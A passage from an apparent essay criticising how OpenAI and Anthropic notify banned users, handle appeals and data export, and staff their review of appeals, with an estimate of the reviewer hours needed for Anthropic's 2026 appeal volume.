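The companies fall short of this, mostly in reliability. OpenAI's help page tells users to look for the reason in the notice they received, but *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify them with details and reasons. It also says that misuse of the complaints process can lead to further action. The warning is fair to people who face hundreds of baseless complaints, though it could frighten someone with a weak but honest case.

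Anthropic lets banned users log in to appeal, delete their account and, in most cases, export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. This access would have spared nextfav much of the damage. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that responses are taking longer than normal, and neither company promises a decision by a set date.

Staffing is a weak excuse for that. At ten minutes each, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals from the first half of 2026 would take about 66,000 hours to read, which is full-time work for roughly 75 people over those six months. Difficult cases would take longer, but Anthropic has enough revenue to pay even several hundred reviewers.
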